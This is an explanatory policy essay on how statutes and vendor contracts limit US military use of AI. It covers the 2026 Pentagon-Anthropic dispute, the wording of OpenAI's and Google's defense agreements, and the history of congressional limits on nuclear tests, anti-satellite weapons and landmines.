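# Limits on military AI set by statute and limits set by vendors' contracts

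## How a statute and a contract can each limit a military

A country can pass a law that bars its armed forces from using a technology in a particular way. This statutory limit binds the government whichever supplier it buys from. A company can try to impose the same restriction by selling the technology on condition that the armed forces do not use it that way. This vendor limit may appear in the contract, in a usage policy that comes with the product, or in technical controls that block that use. Legislatures have written statutory limits on weapons for decades. Vendor limits on military use drew little public notice until February 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) moved to exclude the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on its Claude models.

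Those restrictions concerned fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and they had little basis in statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the arrangement that filled this gap "regulation by contract".

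### The two disputed uses

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). The definition depends on who picks the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A missile that steers itself onto a tank chosen by a soldier is only semi-autonomous, as is a weapon sent against one particular formation of tanks. A weapon sent to find and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the directive does not count a general type of target as an operator's selection.

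The directive classes a gun that picks its own targets as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), however, reserves "full autonomy" for weapons with no human supervisor. A promise not to build "fully autonomous weapons" may therefore cover much less than a reader of the directive would expect. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

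Mass domestic surveillance has no settled legal definition. From here on, it means collecting or analyzing information on a country's own residents at scale, without suspicion of each person. This includes running software over a whole city's phone location records to find people who move unusually, even if the government bought the records lawfully, but not wiretapping one suspect under a warrant. The word "analyzing" matters most for AI, since a language model will usually work on data that somebody else has already gathered.

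### Limits that Congress writes

The simplest statutory limit is a permanent ban, which holds until a later Congress repeals it. The Senate Armed Services Committee put one into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A ban covers only the acts named in its text, and this one would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The committee finished its draft in June 2026, but the draft binds nobody unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Much of its language came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense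 Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would amend title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. Rules in title 10 do not lapse with the budget year, but they may contain a waiver, which lets an official set the limit aside under stated conditions.

Under the Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress, so Congress can attach a condition, called a funding rider, to the appropriation. The usual wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures*, is that "none of the funds" in the bill may go to a named purpose. The Antideficiency Act prohibits agencies from spending in breach of such a condition. The activity may remain lawful, but it has no budget.

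Courts presume that a rider in a yearly spending act lasts only for that fiscal year unless its wording clearly makes it permanent, according to the legislative attorney Sean Stiff (Stiff (2021), in *Regular Appropriations Acts*). The word "hereafter" is normally clear enough, but one court refused to accept "hereinafter" as a synonym, and the common phrase "this or any other act" does not by itself extend a rider past the end of the year. When a rider that overrode an older law expires, the older law takes effect again. In *United States v. Vulte* (1914), the Supreme Court applied this rule to two spending acts that had suspended a bonus for service abroad, and the plaintiff could collect the bonus once the acts expired.

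A real rider on surveillance shows that the choice of verb matters too. The blog post *Barb Mikulski Still Thinks You're Stupid about "Target" and "Content"* (2014), from emptywheel, reproduces section 8128 of the spending bill that Congress passed that December. It barred the National Security Agency (NSA) from using the money to target a US person under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the agency collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Section 702 already forbade such targeting. Critics were complaining that officials searched the collected material for Americans' messages, and negotiators had substituted this text for an amendment that would have stopped those searches. According to an automated summary, PRIA's *HR9495*, the House's spending bill for fiscal year 2027 contains a similar rider on the NSA, as one would expect of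 a rule that expires every year.

Congress can also require the military to report its conduct without restricting it. Up to the 2026 NDAA, Congress preferred such reporting duties for autonomous weapons. The NDAA for 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The NDAA for 2025 adds a yearly report, through 2029, listing the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved, refused, exempted from review or still has under review (*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). The NDAA for 2026 requires notice of each waiver of the directive, including the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text in AGORA. The department may put sensitive matter in a classified annex.

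The last form is a law that implements a treaty. A treaty binds the United States toward other countries, but prosecutors at home generally need an act of Congress before they can charge anyone under it. To implement the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, Congress passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which made it a federal crime to develop or possess those weapons. If a president withdrew from either convention, the criminal law would remain in force until Congress repealed it. No such law exists for autonomous weapons because there is no treaty to implement. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under a United Nations weapons convention, but that forum acts by consensus, and the United States does not support a ban.

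### Why Directive 3000.09 is a different thing

Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is a policy that the Department of Defense wrote for itself, though people often cite it as if it were American law. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version in January 2023. The department did not need a vote of Congress for either version, and it would not need one to rewrite the directive.

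Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports," as the Congressional Research Service notes. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase that the US government has described as deliberately flexible. It also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces field it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, whose office approves the directive, can also waive the review, the core of the policy, in cases of urgent military need.

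The directive also leaves out cyber operations, mines and unarmed platforms. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown its own armed drones. The Senate committee's draft would write the review into statute, which would greatly change who could abolish the requirement but change little about what a weapons developer has to do.

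### Three routes by which a vendor's limit reaches the Pentagon

A vendor's limit binds only the parties who agreed to it, so the first question is who signed which agreement. The Pentagon buys AI in three main ways.

On the first, the government and the vendor sign an ordinary procurement contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules. The vendor's leverage depends on which part of the FAR applies. When an agency buys a commercial product on commercial terms, it starts from the seller's standard conditions, including the acceptable-use policy, and has to bargain for broader use. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, also by Tillipman, points out that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, contrary to commentators who treated Anthropic's restrictions as an oddity. If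 the agency orders from a schedule already negotiated by the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, it accepts those terms and can change little. A fully negotiated procurement gives officials the most room to write their own terms, but it is slow, and agencies in a hurry for AI tend to avoid it.

The second route is an other transaction, or OT, which is also an agreement directly between the department and the vendor. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) describes OTs as generally exempt from procurement laws and regulations. The two sides negotiate the terms, so a vendor can write in its restrictions, and the department can insist on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the product for whatever the law permits and leaves no room for further vendor limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office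 gave Anthropic a two-year prototype OT worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. The statute that governs disputes over ordinary contracts does not cover OTs, so the parties may have no dispute procedure unless they write one into the agreement. Officials must report prototype and production OTs in the federal procurement database, according to the Defense Acquisition University (DAU's *Contracting Cone*), but entries record the award and its value, not the clauses.

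On the third route, the military buys a finished system from an integrator, a contractor that builds another firm's model into its own product. Claude reached classified networks this way, inside the Maven Smart System made by the data company Palantir. The Pentagon has an agreement with the integrator, and the integrator has a separate one with the developer. Because the Pentagon is not a party to the second agreement, the developer's restrictions bind the military only if the integrator wrote them into its own deal with the Pentagon. Tillipman warns that when a company also has a direct agreement with the Pentagon, as Anthropic did, that agreement may not settle how soldiers use the model in the field.

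### Four tests and the question of reach

Four tests allow a comparison between limits as different as these.

*Durability* is whether the limit stays in force through a change of officeholder, a change of supplier, or a war. A limit can be durable even if people ignore it for decades.

*Enforcement* means who can act on a breach and how soon. An official who can block a use before it happens has a different power from a company that can sue for money afterwards.

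*Openness* is whether anyone outside the executive branch can learn of a breach, and it comes in degrees. A classified annex that reaches a congressional committee only narrowly meets this test, because the public cannot read it.

The test of *legitimacy* is who authorized the rule and who can revise it, not whether the rule is wise. A company may set a better limit than Congress and still have no mandate from anyone but its owners.

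The tests can conflict. Because elected members must vote for a funding rider again each year, it does well on legitimacy but poorly on durability.

The two kinds of limit also differ in *reach*, meaning whether they bind the buyer or only one seller. A statutory limit on the Pentagon covers every product the Pentagon uses, including software its own engineers write, but it wouldn't cover the CIA unless Congress included it. A vendor's limit covers only that company's product, so the Pentagon may find another seller that doesn't impose it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff in March 2026, in remarks Tillipman quotes, that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want."

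### One restriction, written twice

Suppose that the aim is to keep AI from killing a person whom no human being has chosen as a target. As an invented statute it might run:

> No member or employee of the Department of Defense may use an artificial intelligence system to engage a human target unless an operator has approved that target. The Secretary may waive this section for up to 90 days by written notice to the defense committees.

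As an invented contract clause:

> Customer shall not use the Model to engage a human target unless an operator has approved that target. Supplier may suspend access upon a material breach.

The statute and the contract clause are nearly identical at their core. The statute covers any AI system from any source and binds each new Secretary of Defense. It lasts until Congress repeals it, even in wartime, although the Secretary can waive it for three months at a time. The clause covers only "the Model" and ends with the agreement, which is soon for a two-year prototype deal. The department can escape the clause earlier by buying from another vendor.

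The clause may have an advantage over the statute in enforcement. A soldier who broke the statute might face discipline, and Congress could hold hearings or cut funds, but only after somebody has died. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers and monitors its use could in principle cut off access the same day, provided it detects the breach and keeps control of the system. If the software runs on government machines, the supplier is left with a legal claim that may take months or years to resolve.

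Neither the statute nor the contract is clearly more open to outside scrutiny. Anyone can read the statute, and a waiver triggers a notice to people outside the executive branch, but a breach without a waiver triggers no notice. The contract clause may be secret, but the supplier is also outside the executive branch, and its engineers might notice a misuse that committee staff would never hear about, though they may not be legally allowed to tell anyone.

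The two are less evenly matched on legitimacy, where the statute is stronger. Passing or changing a statute requires the agreement of both chambers of Congress and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A contracting official and a company's lawyers agree to a contract clause, and they can amend it a week later without telling the public. If the model reaches the military through an integrator, the clause may not appear in any document the Pentagon has signed.

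## What the 2026 AI contracts say and who interprets them

### The "any lawful use" baseline

The real agreements of 2026 are messier than the invented clause about approving targets, partly because the Pentagon had already decided what it wanted them to contain. On January 9 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also called itself since September 2025, issued its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Near the end, Hegseth wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. The demand for unconstrained models goes further than the contract language, because a model's training or a filter can block a lawful request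 even when the contract restricts nothing. Tillipman reads the memo as covering those technical guardrails too.

Hegseth also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow AI projects. Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, and the memo's public text does not exempt it. A contract that takes its limits from department policy may therefore depend on rules that officials can waive without rewriting them.

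The General Services Administration (GSA) at first drafted equally broad terms for civilian agencies. Its proposed contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies," but the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The clause might therefore have left refusals that come from training in place while overriding the vendor's usage policy. It would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms and made an integrator responsible for the developer whose AI it used. The two sides could have revised the license paragraph in an individual order, so a vendor with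 enough leverage could have negotiated to restore its limits.

Industry objected, and GSA published a revision on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new license covers only the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order. The law firm's summary does not mention the no-refusal rule. By contrast, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, requires the military and the intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their people depend on.

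### Three kinds of term

Anthropic accepted lawful use as the general rule and asked for two exceptions, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive named them as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both exceptions would apply regardless of what the law permits. Amodei argued that the law permits too much surveillance, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work. On weapons, he objected mainly that current models are not reliable enough, and allowed that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defense later.

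Even a flat exclusion needs interpreting. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely," which arguably leaves out the supervised guns that Directive 3000.09 counts as autonomous. He also wrote that the two uses "have never been included" in Anthropic's Pentagon contracts. This could mean that the contracts ban them, or that the contracts list the permitted uses and omit these two. In the second case, adding "any lawful use" would permit them wherever they are lawful.

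OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic, and published some clauses the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract wording on the same page is narrower. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The standard in Directive 3000.09 is human judgment rather than human control. If no rule requires human control over a given weapon, this clause does not restrict that weapon.

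The public knows Google's late-April agreement only through press reports. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed The Information's account, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon may use Google's models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose." Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed the lawful-use term with a source and described the deal as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, Google amended an existing contract, and the new text states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight.

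Two other terms weaken that sentence. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. As reported, the sentence about surveillance and weapons records an expectation that Google cannot enforce. The human oversight condition may also apply to surveillance, in which case an analyst's review of the model's output might satisfy it. In a public statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google expresses pride in supporting national security and discloses none of these terms.

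On May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies and left Anthropic out, DW reported. Oracle became the eighth. Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, all for "lawful operational use." The announcement of Oracle's deal, which Oracle (2026) also published, says "lawful use." Neither announcement discloses any contract terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement OpenAI made in February carried over unchanged. If one company's agreement limited how the department could use its AI, the department would still have seven other suppliers.

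| Agreement | What the public can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | The company's description of its two exceptions | The contract, including whether it bans the two uses or omits them |
| OpenAI, February 2026, with March additions | Selected clauses and the company's commentary | The rest of the agreement, including the type of contract |
| Google, April 2026 | A general company statement | The contract; the reported terms come from unnamed sources |
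| Eight companies, May 2026 | Press releases | All the terms |

The government's own instructions are easier to access. Hegseth's memo, the first GSA draft and the presidential memorandum are all public, although Hegseth's memo has a classified annex and the presidential memorandum calls for one.

### OpenAI's surveillance sentence, word by word

OpenAI's February clauses barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information." These terms could be read to allow monitoring under any rule at all, or monitoring of data that anyone could buy. The Intercept (2026) reports that Altman announced stricter terms after criticism of such vagueness. The first of two new sentences OpenAI published on March 2 begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and cites the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It forbids the department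 to use the system "intentionally" for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals."

The opening phrase could reinforce the ban, meaning that the model may not conduct domestic surveillance and the named laws are further reasons why. Or it could limit the ban to surveillance that those laws already forbid, in which case the sentence adds no new prohibition. Tillipman finds the second reading more likely because the agreement's other limits also refer to existing legal authorities.

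The word "intentionally" narrows the prohibition further. Suppose analysts run the model over phone location records the government has bought, looking for foreign agents near a naval base, and the output includes the daily routines of several thousand local residents. The department could say that it intended to find foreign agents and that the rest was incidental. Tillipman warns that compliance would then depend on how officials characterize the task, whatever its effect, and that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition." A definition that covered foreseeable by-products would close the gap, as would a requirement to report them, but the published text contains neither.

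"Domestic surveillance" has no definition there either, and the two companies' accounts suggest that the definition matters. OpenAI writes that the department "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal." Amodei objects that some of it is legal. Both statements can be true only if the phrase has two meanings. If the department counts as surveillance only what the law already forbids, its promise not to conduct any adds no new restriction. The term "U.S. persons" also leaves some people out, since FISA's definition covers citizens and lawful permanent residents but not, for instance, a student on a visa.

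The second new sentence is the best evidence against the skeptical reading. It records the department's understanding that the limit prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by means of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information." The government can lawfully buy such information, so a ban that merely followed the law would not have needed to mention it. OpenAI therefore seems to have obtained a restriction that Congress has not enacted. The restriction applies to an analyst who sets out to follow a particular American through purchased data, but it probably does not protect the residents near the naval base, because the word "deliberate" again makes the limit depend on intent.

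OpenAI also reports that the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the company's services. This assurance is not in the two quoted sentences. According to OpenAI's page, serving those agencies in the future would require "a new agreement." Altman's post, which Townhall reproduces, refers instead to "a follow-on modification to our contract," which would presumably be easier. On March 3, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported, citing Axios, that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision.

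### Who decides what a limit means

Tillipman argues that the main difference between Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's is their framing, because framing determines who has the authority to interpret them. Anthropic reportedly sought explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI defined similar limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets and applies. Under an "any lawful use" agreement, the government decides whether a use is lawful and then acts on its decision. The company can object, but a formal dispute would take months or years. Tillipman writes that even if both sides agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, that consensus lasts only until the government's interpretation changes.

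In the naval base example, Anthropic's exception would leave the company to judge whether the analysis amounts to mass domestic surveillance, and it could withdraw its product if it thought so. Under OpenAI's clause, the department's lawyers would judge whether the analysis is intentional domestic surveillance, and work would proceed on their answer. Under the reported terms of Google's contract, the government would decide, Google could not veto the decision, and Google would have to help change any filter that blocked the query.

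A court could still reject either the supplier's or the Pentagon's reading of a contract clause. Anthropic's interpretation would have mattered because Anthropic might have been able to stop the service before any court ruled. Interpretive authority in Tillipman's sense therefore depends heavily on who can act first, and a vendor without that ability would get much less from clear wording. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

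OpenAI's defense of its agreement starts from the same point. It argues that its red lines are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because they do not depend on wording alone. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the technical controls around the models), and its own security-cleared staff stay involved. OpenAI says it can therefore verify independently that nobody crosses the lines, and could terminate the contract if someone did. It adds that other labs had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

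Keeping its models in the cloud is a weaker safeguard against fully autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company reasons that its models cannot power such weapons because the weapons would need the model on board, but the directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. A model on a distant server could select targets and send them to a drone for as long as the data link held. Cloud deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical but leaves others possible, so OpenAI would still have to detect and block such uses.

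Tillipman grants that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, but asks which provision prevails if it blocks a use that "all lawful purposes" would allow. The published clauses do not settle this. Hegseth's January memo suggested that the government would want the use to prevail, and the June presidential memorandum made this clearer. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can prevent the use of a system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's freedom to update its filters at its own discretion appears to be such a power. If agencies apply the memorandum literally, OpenAI will have to rely on the wording of its contract rather than on its safety stack.

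### Does freezing the law add anything to it?

OpenAI says that its contract cites the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today," and that use of its models must therefore still meet the current standards even if the government later relaxes them.

A contract clause that permits whatever the law permits at the time of use forbids nothing extra. It only lets the vendor claim breach of contract when the government breaks the law. If the clause instead freezes the rules at the date of signing, the government must satisfy both those rules and current law. The frozen rules are redundant if the law becomes stricter, but if it becomes looser, they may be all that keeps the old limit in place. They don't limit uses that the old rules never restricted.

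A freeze therefore matters most for rules the Pentagon can loosen on its own. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without congressional approval, but it cannot amend FISA or the Fourth Amendment.

The published clauses do not clearly support OpenAI's description. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 as "dtd 25 January 2023," the only date in the clauses that could fix a version. The preceding sentence, on human control, refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy." The years attached to the surveillance statutes do not identify a version, because 1978 is the year Congress first passed FISA, which it has amended many times since. An unpublished definition might fix the version of every law and policy cited. Without one, a court could infer from the single date that the parties knew how to fix a version when they wanted to, and chose not to in the other sentences.

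The presidential memorandum of June 5 tested these clauses by ordering Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The 2023 revision had left the core of the policy unchanged, according to the Pentagon announcement carried in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The new update must fit a policy of faster adoption and no vendor vetoes. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" schedule in a letter to Hegseth about the risks to American and allied forces, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also requires a yearly review, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

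If a new version of DoD Directive 3000.09 let units field AI-enabled weapons with less testing, OpenAI could reasonably argue that its models remain subject to the 2023 requirement of rigorous testing in realistic environments. The Pentagon could reply that the contract's testing sentence, which begins with "Per DoD Directive 3000.09", only describes policy and makes no separate promise, but the words "must undergo" favor OpenAI. If the new version instead removed a requirement for human control over some class of weapon, the undated sentence would most naturally be read to narrow along with the policy, so the contract would permit the use as soon as the directive did. OpenAI could resist only by proving that the freeze extends to that sentence too.

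Even a complete freeze would preserve only a modest limit, because the 2023 directive allows so much. A freeze also lasts no longer than the contract. SiliconANGLE described the March changes as a revision of a deal OpenAI signed in 2025, and reported that the company won a one-year contract in June of that year. If the changes amend that contract, its original term ended in the same month as the president's order.

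Under the order, a vendor that keeps invoking the 2023 directive against a looser successor could also lose the contract that contains the freeze. The order directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the new policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets it similarly.

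## How long statutory limits on weapons have lasted

Congress has written limits on particular weapons since the 1980s, and some of those limits have faced wars, new presidents and changes of party control. OpenAI's contract clauses, by comparison, may last no longer than a one-year deal. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer in In Re Arkansas, counts only a handful of statutes that restrict the military's choice of weapons.

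### Nuclear tests

The United States set off its last nuclear explosion underground in Nevada on September 23, 1992. Seven weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 68 to 26 for an amendment by Senators Mark Hatfield, Jim Exon and George Mitchell to an energy and water spending bill. *Nuclear Testing Ban*, a League of Conservation Voters scorecard entry, describes the amendment's terms: a nine-month pause in testing, then up to 15 tests of the safety and reliability of existing weapons, then an end to underground testing after September 30, 1996. President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision but signed the bill that October.

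The limit on underground nuclear tests began as a funding rider, but its drafters meant it to last. The text in the Congressional Record opens with "Hereafter," the usual mark of a permanent rider, and covers money "for any other fiscal year." The final prohibition forbids underground tests without mentioning money. In 2003 Congress moved that sentence from the spending law into the permanent code, according to Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018).

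In June 1996, before the final prohibition took effect, two opponents of the law, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid, offered an amendment to replace it. The amendment would have had the president report to Congress on nuclear testing and let Congress vote to disapprove the report (Congressional Record, 1996). In a letter that Exon put into the Congressional Record, the Clinton White House replied that the amendment risked "delaying or derailing" the talks on a worldwide test ban. The amendment failed. President Clinton had already extended the pause in 1993, so none of the 15 permitted tests took place.

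The complete ban was then binding law for less than two years. It applied "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date," and would lift automatically if one did. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons* shows that the sentence is still in the code, with the 1996 date unchanged. On its plain wording, the section has not stopped any president from testing underground since 1998.

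Presidents refrained from nuclear testing anyway. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and although the Senate refused to ratify it in 1999, his successors kept the moratorium as policy while the weapons laboratories learned to certify warheads without exploding them. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said within days that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. The 1992 law would not have prevented the president from ordering one. The long pause in American testing is therefore weak evidence that the statute was durable, though the statute did force the first pause.

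### Low-yield warheads

A year after the test limit, Congress restricted the design of new weapons. An amendment by Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse to the NDAA for fiscal year 1994 made it US policy not to conduct research and development "which could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* notes that the ban covered precision low-yield warheads by name. The sponsors were responding to a real proposal by Thomas Dowler and Joseph Howard, two analysts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who had argued in 1991 for very small warheads to use against regional enemies.

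The Spratt-Furse ban had no expiry date. Unlike most limits on weapons, which apply to testing, buying or using them, it applied to work that might one day lead to a weapon, so laboratory managers had to guess how much basic research they could allow.

Some members of Congress stayed interested in small warheads as a way to destroy buried stocks of chemical and biological weapons, and the NDAA for 2001 asked for a study of attacks on deeply buried targets. In March 2003 the Bush administration asked Congress to repeal the ban. The Pentagon complained that the law "has negatively affected" the national strategy against weapons of mass destruction (Kucia, *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research*). The Senate Armed Services Committee agreed to the request. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy tried to restore the ban on the floor (Arms Control Association, *Congress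 Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons*) but lost 51 to 43 on May 20 (Tate 2003, *Congress Nuclear*).

Repeal became law on November 24, 2003, six days short of the ban's tenth anniversary. The repeal allowed research, but the new text, which Justia reproduces, barred the Secretary of Energy from starting "the engineering development phase" of a low-yield weapon without specific authorization from Congress. According to the Congressional Record, Spratt told the House that the administration disavowed any intention of building such weapons but wanted the flexibility to study them, and that it had "basically won that argument."

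### Anti-satellite missiles

In the early 1980s the Air Force was developing a missile for the F-15 fighter to launch at satellites in low orbit. The warhead carried no explosive and destroyed its target by hitting it. Congress restricted tests of the missile one year at a time, and the House and Senate disagreed about how strict the limits should be.

The 1984 compromise forbade testing anti-satellite weapons against an object in space until March 1, 1985, and then allowed up to three tests, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. In June 1985 the House voted 229 to 193 for an amendment by Representative George Brown that would have stopped the tests unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had resumed its own (Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 178*). The Senate had already rejected a ban proposed by Senator John Kerry, 51 to 35, and voted 74 to 9 to permit three tests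 if President Reagan told Congress that they would not wreck arms talks in Geneva (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Backs Final Tests of Anti-Satellite Weapon*).

On September 13, 1985, an F-15 pilot, Major Wilbert Pearson, destroyed an aging American research satellite more than 300 miles up with an antisatellite missile. In December, Congress banned any test of the missile against objects in space through September 30, 1986. The Air Force looked for tests that the wording still allowed, and the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported* quoted a source who said that it wanted two or three more flights to keep "at least some momentum." The ban still allowed launches without a target in space, so in 1986 the Air Force launched the missile and aimed its heat sensor at stars.

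The military clearly wanted the weapon, and the service had planned to modify 20 aircraft and buy 112 missiles, according to The Aviationist's *Celestial Eagle Flight* (2025). In May 1987 Reagan sent Congress a report, the White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), that asked it not to reimpose the moratorium. The House blocked testing for another year, and the Pentagon gave up the program after building 15 missiles and flying five of them.

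The ban then lapsed. In 1988 Brown proposed to continue it indefinitely, but the House rejected the proposal, 205 to 197. The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* quoted nobody who thought the old program would return. Representative Lawrence Coughlin, a Republican, said that development problems as well as congressional opposition had killed it. In February 2008 the Navy shot down a failing American satellite with a missile from a cruiser, which no statute prohibited.

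### Landmines, exported and used

Congress passed one law against exporting antipersonnel mines and another against using them, and the two fared very differently.

The export moratorium, in the NDAA for fiscal year 1993, forbade any sale, transfer or export license for one year from October 23, 1992. Congress extended it repeatedly, and by December 2007 its term was 22 years. The ban cost little in lost sales. According to its findings, as reprinted on CustomsMobile, a site that carries parts of the US Code, the State Department had approved ten commercial export licenses in the previous decade, worth $980,000 in total.

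The moratorium's 22 years ran out in October 2014, and the code shows no later extension, although advocates often describe it as a continuous ban since 1992. After 2014 the limit rested on presidential policy. Clinton had announced a permanent export ban in 1997, but Congress never wrote it into law, according to Human Rights Watch. President Biden renewed the commitment in 2022. In November 2024 his administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and it announced a second shipment within two weeks. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) describes the transfers as "seemingly reversing" the 1992 moratorium, but if the code is complete, the moratorium had already expired. Officials called the transfers a "limited exception" to their own policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

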